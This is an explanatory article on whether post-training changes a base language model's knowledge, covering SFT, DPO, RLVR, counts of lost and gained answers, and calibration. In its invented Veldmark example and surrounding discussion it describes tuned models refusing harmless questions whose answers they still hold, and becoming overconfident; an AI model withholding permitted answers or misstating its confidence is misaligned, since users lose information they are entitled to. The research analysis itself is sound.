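# Does Instruction and Safety Tuning Change What a Base Language Model Knows? The Evidence and How It Is Measured

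## The training stages and what can happen to a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, which produces a base model. Then, in post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The first phase uses far more text, so most of what a model can recall about the world presumably comes from it. Researchers disagree about how post-training affects this knowledge. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training barely changes it and mainly selects a format and style. But post-training could also teach new facts, damage old ones, or train a model to decline questions it could have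 answered.

### What a base model does with a question

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a loss. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss is

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

a sum that grows whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Nothing in it treats a question as a request. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then about Italy, simply extending the pattern.

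He also prints real outputs from two models. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, produced "George W. Bush", then the name of Florida's governor, then fragments about an executive order and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, replied in two sentences with the name and Bush's terms of office. Both outputs contain the right name, so a scoring program that searches for it anywhere in the output would pass both models, though a person reading both outputs in full would call only Tülu's an answer.

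For this reason, researchers often put a few solved examples before the question when they test a base model, a method called few-shot prompting. The most likely continuation is then an answer in the same form.

A "base" model may already have been trained on instruction data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute released the data and the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from every stage. Training the base model took three steps: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and a last step of 50 or 100 billion tokens that added long documents. About 28 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens, summed from the paper's list of sources, are synthetic question-and-answer pairs, worked reasoning or instruction data. The instruction data include examples from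 the post-training set of Tülu 3.

Olmo 3 Base counts as a base model because it was trained only to predict the next token. But comparing it with its tuned versions will miss any effect of the instruction data used in midtraining. That data probably had some effect. In a trial with an earlier mix, Ettinger and colleagues found that including instruction and reasoning data raised the average score on a group of question-answering benchmarks from 66.7 to 68.1, before any post-training.

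### Supervised fine-tuning and the chat template

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers collect prompts, attach a good response to each, and carry on training with the pretraining loss. As Lambert explains, they normally leave the prompt tokens out of the sum, so that for a prompt x and a response y the loss becomes

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict only the reply, not the user's question. Its updates are also smaller than those in pretraining. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

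In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the full training recipe for the assistant of that name, including 939,344 SFT prompts. Over a third of the prompts concern mathematics, and the rest cover code, general chat, other languages, safety and knowledge recall. Human writers or strong models such as GPT-4o wrote the responses. A response from a stronger model can state facts that the base model never learned, and the loss still trains the model to reproduce them. The model may learn those facts, or it may learn a habit of producing confident dates and names, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

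SFT also introduces the chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the turns of a conversation and label each one as a system message (standing instructions from the developer), a user message or an assistant message. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates text until it produces a marker that closes the turn. Post-training data use this format from SFT onwards, so a tuned model receives every question in a format that its base model may never have been trained on.

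The wrapper alone can sharply lower a score. Ettinger and colleagues added the special markers to the instruction data in midtraining and tested the resulting base model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. Accuracy fell from 49.43% to 0. The model had begun to emit the markers in its outputs, and they attribute the fall mainly to the answer-extraction program, which could no longer find the final answer. When they used ordinary words instead of the special markers, accuracy was 46.02%. The test doesn't directly measure recall of facts, but it shows that a model can score zero on a benchmark and still have most of the ability being tested.

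### Preference optimisation and RLVR

SFT shows a model one response to imitate. Preference optimisation uses two responses to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred, y_c, and one that the judge rejected, y_r. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers first train a separate reward model to predict such judgements. They then train the language model, written π, to maximise

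r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and works on the pairs themselves. It maximises

log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ),

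where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two terms counts. Training can widen it by making the chosen response likelier or by making the rejected one less likely, and a rejected response may be full of true statements.

The judge's criteria therefore matter a good deal. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and they drew the rejected one at random from those with a lower average. Because the ratings were averaged, a response with a wrong date could still be chosen if it was helpful and followed instructions well. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues instead took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion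 parameters and the rejected ones from a related model with 0.6 billion, on the principle that a model learns from the difference in quality between the two.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the form of the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model r with a program v(x, y) that checks the answer. The program gives a fixed reward if the answer is right (10 in Tülu 3) and zero otherwise. For this stage of Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used 29,946 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a required number of paragraphs. None of the prompts is purely a request for a fact about the world, so any effect on factual recall was a side effect. Later, the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 also covered code and general chat, with a language model scoring some of the chat responses.

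Until recently, these later stages used little compute compared with pretraining. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek spent 147,000 GPU-hours on the reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning model R1, against 2.8 million on pretraining its base model. He expects the later stages' share to keep growing, so findings about lightly tuned models may not hold for heavily tuned ones.

### Where the safety examples are

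The two open recipes mix safety prompts into their general SFT and preference data, so they don't provide models from immediately before and after a separate safety-tuning stage. In Tülu 3, safety and refusal prompts make up 110,983 of the SFT prompts, or about 12%. They are also about 15% of the pool from which Lambert and colleagues drew the preference data, though the share in the final mixes may differ. The RLVR data contain none. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, safety prompts are about 4% of the SFT mix, and the preference data include another 11,881 safety prompts.

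For each size of Tülu 3, researchers can download the base model and a checkpoint from after each training algorithm (SFT, DPO and RLVR), but there is no separate "safety-tuned" model. As an experiment, Lambert and colleagues trained an SFT model without the safety data. It averaged 74.7 on their safety benchmarks, compared with 93.1 for the model trained with that data, but their list of released models does not include it. Comparing the public SFT model with its base therefore measures the combined effect of the safety, maths, code and chat examples.

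It is hard to check how far this holds for other developers. Both recipes come from the same institute, and the second reused safety prompts from the first. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that developers had not released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on a popular public ranking of chat models.

### Three senses of "the model knows"

Suppose a town called Veldmark has a footbridge that opened in 1931. The example and all its figures below are invented. Saying that a model knows this date can mean at least three things.

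The simplest is that the model answers "1931" when asked. Benchmarks measure this, and the result depends on the wording of the question, the template and the scoring program as well as on the fact.

A different claim is that the date can be read from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes the question. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from those numbers. A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information in its output.

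The remaining sense is that the model can answer with limited help, such as few-shot examples, repeated samples or a small amount of training. Giving this help is usually called elicitation. The help has to be limited because enough of it would teach the model the fact. If the extra training includes the Veldmark date, a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the model already knew it. Training on the dates of other bridges is fairer, since it can show the model what kind of answer to give without supplying the Veldmark date.

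These tests often give different results. A base model that answers a bare question with more questions fails the plain test but may pass the test with help. A model that has learned to refuse may fail the plain test even though a probe can still recover the date.

### Four outcomes for one date

Tuning could add the Veldmark date, erase it, make it easier or harder to reach, or leave it in place but withheld, meaning that the model could give the date but has learned to respond in some other way. The table shows what happens in each case when the model is asked "When did the Veldmark footbridge open?", with separate rows for easier and harder access. The few-shot columns show the number of samples out of 100 in which the model answers "1931" when the prompt is plain text with solved examples about other bridges and no chat template.

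| What tuning did | Base model, few-shot | Tuned model, asked in chat | Tuned model, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the date | 1 | "1931" | 70 |
| Erased it | 60 | "1958" | 1 |
| Made it harder to reach | 60 | "1958" | 55 |
| Made it easier to reach | 60 | "1931" | 60 |
| Left it in place but withheld | 60 | "I can't help with that." | 60 |

Someone who only chats with the tuned model sees the same wrong answer, "1958", in two of these cases and cannot tell from it which has happened. In one, the date is gone, and the model produces 1931 about as often as it would by guessing a year of the century at random. In the other, the date is nearly as available as before, but tuning has made the model less likely to retrieve it when asked in the chat format.

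A correct answer is also ambiguous. If the base model answered the bare question with another question and the tuned model answers "1931", tuning may have added the date or only made it easier to elicit. The base model's few-shot result distinguishes these two cases. A refusal alone doesn't show whether the tuned model still has the date. The model might decline because tuning erased the date, or because developers trained it to decline some harmless questions. The Tülu 3 safety data, for example, include incomplete and indeterminate requests as well as dangerous ones.

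Sampling the chat answer many times gives limited help in telling whether a fact is hard to reach or gone. Suppose each sample has a 5% chance of giving "1931" if the date is hard to reach and a 1% chance, the rate of guessing, if it is gone. In 20 samples, the first model has a 64% chance of producing the date at least once, and the second has an 18% chance. In 300 samples, even the model that lacks the date has a 95% chance of producing it at least once. A single correct sample in a large batch is therefore weak evidence that the model still has the date, and researchers need to compare the frequency of the right answer with the frequency expected from guessing.

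Erasure is also much harder to establish than survival. If a new wording raises accuracy on the date well above the guessing rate, and nothing in the prompt gave the date away, the tuned model still had it. If ten wordings, a probe and some training on other bridges all fail to recover the date, it may be gone, or an eleventh wording might have worked, so a finding of erasure depends on which methods the researchers tried. A real fact can also fit more than one row of the table. Tuning might lower the few-shot figure from 60 to 30 and also teach the model to hedge, which would be partial loss and partial withholding of the same date.

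## Asking the same questions before and after tuning

A direct way to see how tuning changed a model's knowledge is to ask the base model and the tuned model the same questions. Developers often report the result as two average scores, which can hide most of the change. Suppose a base model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If tuning makes it get 10 of those wrong and 10 others right, the tuned model also scores 70, the same as if tuning had changed nothing. Finding out whether tuning removed knowledge therefore requires comparing the answers question by question.

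OpenAI published one such pair of averages in 2023, when it released GPT-4. It tested the base model, and the same model after RLHF, on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability. Recalculating the averages from the 28 pairs of scores gives the same figures. Scores on individual exams changed much more. On the Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take, chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7% and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Scores rose on thirteen exams and fell on fifteen, and the average change, up or down, was 5.5 points.

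OpenAI's average also gives a 25-question maths contest the same weight as a set of 1,080 medical questions. If every question counts equally, the RLHF model gave seven fewer correct answers out of 3,338, so a rise of 0.3 points becomes a fall of 0.2. Either way, the overall change is close to zero, but many individual answers changed. At least 68 went from right to wrong in the fifteen exams where the score fell, and at least 61 went from wrong to right in the thirteen where it rose. The true numbers could be several times larger, because losses and gains also cancel within each exam.

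Some of these changes were probably due to chance. OpenAI sampled the model's explanations with some randomness, and a change of three questions on a 25-question contest is weak evidence of a real difference. OpenAI used only multiple-choice questions for this comparison because its way of sampling longer answers would probably have favoured the model that follows instructions.

Average scores for more recent open models are similarly steady on some tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that, across the released stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, post-training changed accuracy by only a few points on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), but by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

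### Counting lost and gained answers

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the changes one question at a time. They put each question to a model before and after a stretch of training, which gives four possible outcomes. The model can be right both times, wrong both times, right and then wrong (a lost answer), or wrong and then right (a gained answer). For a test of N questions, the two rates of change are

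L = (number right before and wrong after) / N

G = (number wrong before and right after) / N.

Harmon and colleagues call L "forgetting" and G "backward transfer". The terms come from continual learning, the study of models trained on one task after another. Neither rate by itself shows that a model forgot or learned anything, because both depend only on its answers.

The change in average accuracy is G − L. In the invented test above, L and G are both 10%, so the average doesn't change. The conventional measure of forgetting is the fall in accuracy, or zero if accuracy rose, so it would be zero here. Harmon and colleagues used both measures on the same coding models and found substantially more losses with the question-by-question count.

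### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so a model can be right by guessing. If it guesses correctly before tuning and wrongly afterwards, the question counts as a lost answer even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. With two options per question, two models that guess at random will show a loss rate of 25%, because half the first model's guesses are right and the second model gets half of those questions wrong.

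To estimate how many losses come from guessing, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. With four options, there are then three wrong guesses for every lucky one. The lucky guesses must therefore equal the wrong answers divided by three, or in general

lucky guesses = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1).

A chance loss needs a lucky guess before tuning and a wrong answer afterwards. Multiplying the two rates gives

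expected chance losses = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

They subtract this from L and set any negative result to zero. Expected chance gains equal the same product, so the correction subtracts the same amount from losses and gains.

Suppose accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70%. The expected share of lucky guesses before tuning is 0.20/3, or about 6.7% of all questions. Multiplying this by the 30% error rate after tuning gives 2%, so if the raw loss is 10%, the corrected loss is 8%. Harmon and colleagues use this example but give the corrected loss as "about 6%", as they did in their 2025 preprint, and that figure doesn't follow from their formula. They show no working, but leaving out the division by 3 would give 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, which may be where the number came from. The mistake affects only the illustration if their code follows the printed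 formula.

The example also assumes that tuning produced no gains. A 10-point fall means that losses exceeded gains by 10 points, so if 4% of the answers were gains, the raw loss was 14%.

The correction depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options. A real model may rule out two options and choose between the others, or favour the same wrong option every time. If it makes the same choice before and after tuning, fewer answers will change by chance than the formula predicts, and the correction will remove too much.

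The formula's other assumption is that guesses before and after tuning are independent, so a question that the model guessed before tuning is no more likely than any other to be wrong afterwards. But the tuned model often can't answer the same questions that the base model couldn't. Suppose an unchanged model takes a four-option test twice, scores 80% each time, and guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer. Lucky guesses then make up 6.7% of its first answers, and three quarters of those will be wrong on the second run, which is 5% of all questions. The formula multiplies 6.7% by the overall error rate of 20% and removes only 1.3 points. The remaining 3.7 points would look like lost knowledge, and an equal number would look like gains.

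Harmon and colleagues checked for noise by running every test at least three times with different random seeds. In a second version of their measure, they counted only questions on which two runs agreed, both before and after tuning. The two measures were highly correlated across the sub-benchmarks and showed the same overall trends. The results also include an approximate control, INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model made by continuing reinforcement learning on an already tuned model. It lost 1.3% of answers and gained 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that this training left the model largely unchanged. If so, false losses in a strong model come to little more than one percentage point. A small base model guesses more often, so its results may well contain more noise.

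### Losses and gains in released models

The study compares nearly 30 pairs of models, each a trained model and the model it started from, on about 100 sub-benchmarks. Harmon and colleagues call a loss rate below 10% low, one from 10% to 20% moderate, and a higher one high. For instruction tuning, they compare released base models with the released "Instruct" versions, so the figures combine the effects of every stage the developer ran in between.

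The table gives corrected rates for two models trained from the same base, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One is Meta's Instruct version. The other is R1 Distill, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on reasoning written by its larger model, R1. The totals also include two groups of questions, on common sense and language, that the table doesn't list.

| Group of questions | Instruct: lost | Instruct: gained | R1 Distill: lost | R1 Distill: gained |
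|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% | 29.0% | 2.8% |
| General knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% | 11.7% | 10.8% |
| Liberal arts | 7.6% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% | 6.4% | 19.3% |
| Logic | 10.9% | 17.0% | 4.8% | 28.9% |
| Maths, multiple-choice | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.3% | 35.0% |
| Maths, written answer | 1.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 49.2% |
| Total | 10.8% | 11.4% | 9.3% | 15.4% |

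The Instruct model's losses and gains nearly cancel, so tuning barely moved its average even though more than a fifth of the answers changed. After correcting for guessing, Harmon and colleagues estimate that the Llama base model knew 54.5% of the answers, so a loss of 10.8 points is about a fifth of what it knew. Losses in written maths are low because the base model could solve only 3.7% of those problems to begin with.

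Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B lost less. The Instruct version lost 6.7% of answers, under a tenth of the 72.3% that the base model knew, and gained 8.2%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained from the same base, lost 5.4% and gained 10.3%, and its score in written maths rose by 54.8 points. For both base models, reasoning training produced slightly fewer losses than ordinary instruction tuning and larger gains, mostly in maths and logic.

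Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct was the one exception to this pattern. It lost 21.4% of its base model's answers and gained only 6.7%. Harmon and colleagues read its outputs and found that it often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced stray text in several languages. Its losses shrank when they used another language model, instead of a fixed text-matching rule, to pick out the final answers. At least some of the lost answers were therefore correct ones that the rule had missed.

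### Whether the losses are losses of facts

Harmon and colleagues report that losses were highest in culture and general knowledge. These group names are misleading, so the result does not establish that tuning mainly damages factual recall. "Culture" consists of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems for language models. In one, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and in the other it recommends a film to go with several others. "General knowledge" includes two sets of MMLU questions, on global facts and miscellaneous topics, but also an object-counting task and a reading comprehension test based on short stories. A model can get worse at counting objects or understanding stories without losing any facts about the world.

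Most factual questions are in other groups. Liberal arts covers history, geography, law and politics, and science and technology covers subjects such as anatomy, astronomy and medicine. The Llama Instruct model lost 7.6% of answers in liberal arts and 5.9% in science and technology, but gained more than it lost in both. Qwen2.5 32B Instruct lost 5.3% and 4.4%. These groups are better evidence about factual knowledge than culture because they contain far more sub-benchmarks, and they point to modest losses.

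The effect of model size also varies across groups of questions. Between the 3-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, total losses from instruction tuning fell from 8.5% to 6.7%. In the related coding models, they fell from 13.0% to 8.4%. Losses fell even though the larger models gave more correct answers before tuning and so had more to lose. But in the general-knowledge group, the ordinary Qwen models' losses rose from 6.8% at 3 billion parameters to 15.0% at 7 billion and 23.4% at 14 billion, then fell to 15.3% at 32 billion. The improvement in the total came from other groups, especially logic, where losses fell from 10.9% to 4.6%.

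Gains from instruction tuning showed no clear trend with model size. Harmon and colleagues write in one place that larger models gained more and in another that they gained less. In their appendix, the total gain fell from 10.5% for the smallest ordinary Qwen model to 8.2% for the largest, but rose slightly from 7.4% to 7.6% for the coding models.

### Different prompts for the two models

Harmon and colleagues prompted base and tuned models differently. They gave base models few-shot prompts. They gave tuned models no examples, but told them to reason step by step and put the letter of the answer on the last line, and they used the chat template where one existed. A difference between the two scores could therefore come from the training, the prompt or both.

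Their tests of Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by pretraining Qwen2.5 further on code, show why they did this. With a chat template and no examples, the coding models seemed to have lost a large share of the original model's answers, but they were often replying in code that contained the answer. With solved examples in the prompt, the measured losses were much smaller.

Other base models can't use a chat prompt at all. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, produced gibberish when the prompt contained chat markers. The experimenters gave the base model plain text instead and kept the chat format for the tuned version. They acknowledge that this mixes the effects of post-training and the template. They suggest using solved examples in a matching format for a cleaner comparison, but did not run one.

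Giving each model the prompt that suits it best is a reasonable way to estimate what each can do, but it makes the causes of a change harder to identify. The choice of prompts could explain part of both main patterns in the results. On MMLU, Harmon and colleagues gave base models examples with answers but no reasoning, while tuned models could reason at length before answering. Written reasoning helps with maths and logic, so some of the gains in those areas may come from the prompt. It may also have hidden some losses, if a tuned model worked out an answer that it could no longer recall directly.

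On the culture tasks, the difference probably favored the base models instead, because only they were given solved examples. Deciding whether a sentence about sport is "plausible", or which film goes best with four others, depends partly on what the test's designers had in mind, and solved examples show this. The missing examples may therefore explain some of the tuned models' large losses in culture. They would also explain why both Llama models did so badly there, despite their different training.

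Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, show that the prompt can greatly change how much worse a tuned model appears than its base version. They tested 16 models with between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters, mostly on maths, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% of the problems in GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark, and the tuned version solved 91.5%. Without examples, the base model solved 90.8% and the tuned model about 58%, a gap of 32.67 points.

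Munjal and colleagues also sampled the two kinds of model differently, which weakens this comparison. For base models, they started a separate answer from each of the most likely first tokens, then always chose the most likely next token. For tuned models, they sampled randomly. The gap between base and tuned scores therefore reflects both training and sampling. The tuned model's own two scores don't have this problem, and they still differ by about 33 points.

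They found that the scoring program matters too. On Math-500, a set of harder maths problems, a standard grader put the tuned version of Qwen3-14B 10.8 points behind its base. A second grader, which was better at recognising equivalent mathematical notation, put it only 0.8 points behind. For Kimi-K2, one of the largest models in the study, the two graders ranked the base and tuned versions in opposite order, though by less than a point. A count of lost answers would include all of these errors.

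A better test would run both models several times on each kind of prompt. If an answer disappeared only when the solved examples were removed, the prompt would be the more likely cause, but if it disappeared under both prompts, tuning would be more likely. Harmon and colleagues partly did this with the coding models, but their figures for instruction tuning and reasoning training each come from a single pairing of prompts.

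### Lost answers and lost knowledge

Even a perfectly matched test would show only what a model answers. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a lost answer may be a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and that a gained answer often reflects better elicitation rather than new knowledge. In the Veldmark example, a change from "1931" to "1958" counts as a lost answer whether tuning erased the date or only made it harder to elicit. On a multiple-choice test, a refusal would usually count as a lost answer too.

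A gained answer is ambiguous in the same way. *Represented but misread* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this by comparing base models' answers about negated statements with what a probe can read from their activations. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, another open model, the probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but OLMo 2's own answers followed the truth only weakly, and Apertus tended to rate the false statements above the true ones. Post-training corrected the answers. A simple before-and-after test would have counted these as gained answers, although the base models already represented the truth of the statements internally. The result concerns how models handle "not" and may not hold for ordinary facts, which a base model may not represent at all.

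Lost answers need a different check, such as a controlled fine-tuning experiment that tests whether they return after brief retraining that doesn't supply them. Without such a check, the loss rates are best read as upper estimates of how much these models forgot on the tested questions. Format errors, unsuitable prompts and remaining chance changes mostly add false losses to the count. The extra reasoning that tuned models did on MMLU lowers the count, so the estimate isn't a strict upper bound.

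### Why continual-learning studies find larger losses

The losses in released models are smaller than many researchers would have expected. Most of the earlier studies listed by Harmon and colleagues found severe forgetting when a model was trained on new material in sequence. In one, by Luo and colleagues, continual fine-tuning lowered MMLU accuracy by around 10%, and among models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost more. That figure is the net fall in average accuracy, after gains offset some of the losses. On the same kind of measure, the Llama and Qwen Instruct models described above showed no fall.

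The difference probably has to do with the training data. Continual-learning studies often train on a few narrow tasks in turn, whereas developers of general assistants mix many subjects. Results within the newer study fit this explanation. OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that NVIDIA fine-tuned for maths, lost 28.8% of answers, nearly three times as many as Meta's Instruct model, and gained 4.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on coding problems lost 17.7% and gained 6.7%. The amount of training mattered as well. The 32-billion-parameter s1.1 model, trained only briefly on a small set of reasoning examples, lost just 3.9% of the answers that its Instruct starting point had given.

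These comparisons aren't controlled, because the models also differ in their starting points and training methods. Format errors also inflate the narrow models' losses. When the answer options were numbers, some of the coding models gave the number instead of the option's letter. Harmon and colleagues used a language model to check for such cases, and report that this mainly corrected outliers and left the overall trends unchanged.

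Their study also can't show which stage of instruction tuning caused the losses, since it compares only the first and last models. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) investigated that question by applying CapTrack, a set of tests for forgetting, to models of up to 80 billion parameters. They found that supervised fine-tuning on instructions caused the largest changes relative to the starting model. Preference optimisation caused smaller changes and could partly restore lost abilities. A restored ability may never have gone away, although the later stage could also have taught it again.

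## Comparing the confidence of base and tuned models

Counts of lost and gained answers ignore the probability a language model gives each answer. Suppose a base model gives 1931 a probability of 95% as the date of the Veldmark footbridge, and gives its date for another bridge only 40%. If such probabilities match how often the model is right, it has some information about which of its dates are reliable. Tuning could leave both dates unchanged but raise both probabilities to 99%. The counts would not change, but a user could no longer tell from the model's confidence which date to check.

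Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives many answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right.

### Expected calibration error

Most studies measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's N answers into M bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin Bₘ, they compare the share of right answers, acc(Bₘ), with the average confidence, conf(Bₘ). The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

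ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It gives 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets 20 right, and gives 60 with 90% confidence and gets 54 right. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Tuning then raises the confidence levels to 80% and 98% without changing any answers. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are now 0.30 and 0.08, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.168.

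Now suppose that tuning instead gives every answer a confidence of 74%, the model's overall accuracy. The ECE is zero again, but confidence no longer separates reliable answers from doubtful ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out this weakness and describes two other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

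| Invented model, 74 of 100 right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.154 | 0.75 |
| Tuned, confidence raised | 0.168 | 0.194 | 0.75 |
| Tuned, same confidence for every answer | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |

Only the last model has lost information about which answers are reliable, yet its ECE is perfect. A model can therefore have a low ECE without this information, and a rise in ECE after tuning doesn't show that tuning removed it.

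### Separating the weights from the chat template

A tuned model differs from its base in its weights and usually also in the format of its prompts. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tried to separate the effects of these two differences. They gave four-option MMLU questions to six pairs of base and tuned models. Each base model received a plain-text prompt, and its tuned counterpart received both that prompt and a version in its chat template. In each case, they measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D as the next token.

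| Model | Accuracy (%): base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, template | ECE: base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
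| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1 | 71.8 | 72.9 | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Every tuned model answered more questions correctly than its base but was worse calibrated. With the same prompt, expected calibration error (ECE) was on average 0.131 higher for the tuned model than for its base, and the new weights must account for this rise. Adding the template raised ECE by another 0.027.

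Model families differ in ways these averages don't show. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weights added 5.1 points and the template 4.9. For the 70B version, the template added slightly more than the weights. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the weights caused most of the increase, and for Qwen3 4B the template made almost no difference.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not run the base models with a chat template, so they can't say whether the format would have harmed those models too. Their estimate of the template's share is approximate because the wording of the two prompts also differs slightly. The tuned models' weights combine the effects of every post-training stage, so the design can't separate one stage's effect from another's.

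Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, but their ECE figures look like scores for the top answer alone. A model that was completely certain of every answer and wrong 42% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over its top answers. The tuned Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 42% of the questions and has an ECE of 0.42. If the figures do cover only top answers, this model was almost fully certain of every answer it gave.

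### The same answer from the user or the assistant

People who use a chatbot rarely see token probabilities, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also prompted the models to rate their confidence in each of the four answer options. One method, P(True), asked a model whether an answer was correct and measured the probability of "true". The others asked for a percentage or a choice on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The tuned models were again worse calibrated. With P(True), the average ECE was 0.096 for the base models, 0.272 for the tuned models without the template and 0.288 with it.

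However, some base models had a low ECE even though their confidence was a poor guide to which options were right. Only one option in four is right, so a model that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188, so it was well calibrated but hardly more confident in right options than in wrong ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a similar ECE, 0.027, but a Brier score of 0.099, so its confidence was informative.

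In the next experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues held the weights fixed and changed who seemed to have given the answer. They put the same option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study of base models at Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) noted that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from someone else's. A chat template provides one by labeling each turn as the user's or the assistant's.

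The models were more confident in answers from the assistant's turn, by 15.8 points on average with P(True) and 26.8 points on the verbal scale. Their confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the assistant gave the answers, and to between 135% and 243% when the user did. Moving the answer to the user's message also lowered the average ECE:

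| Method | Base model | Tuned, assistant's answer | Tuned, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Verbal scale | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

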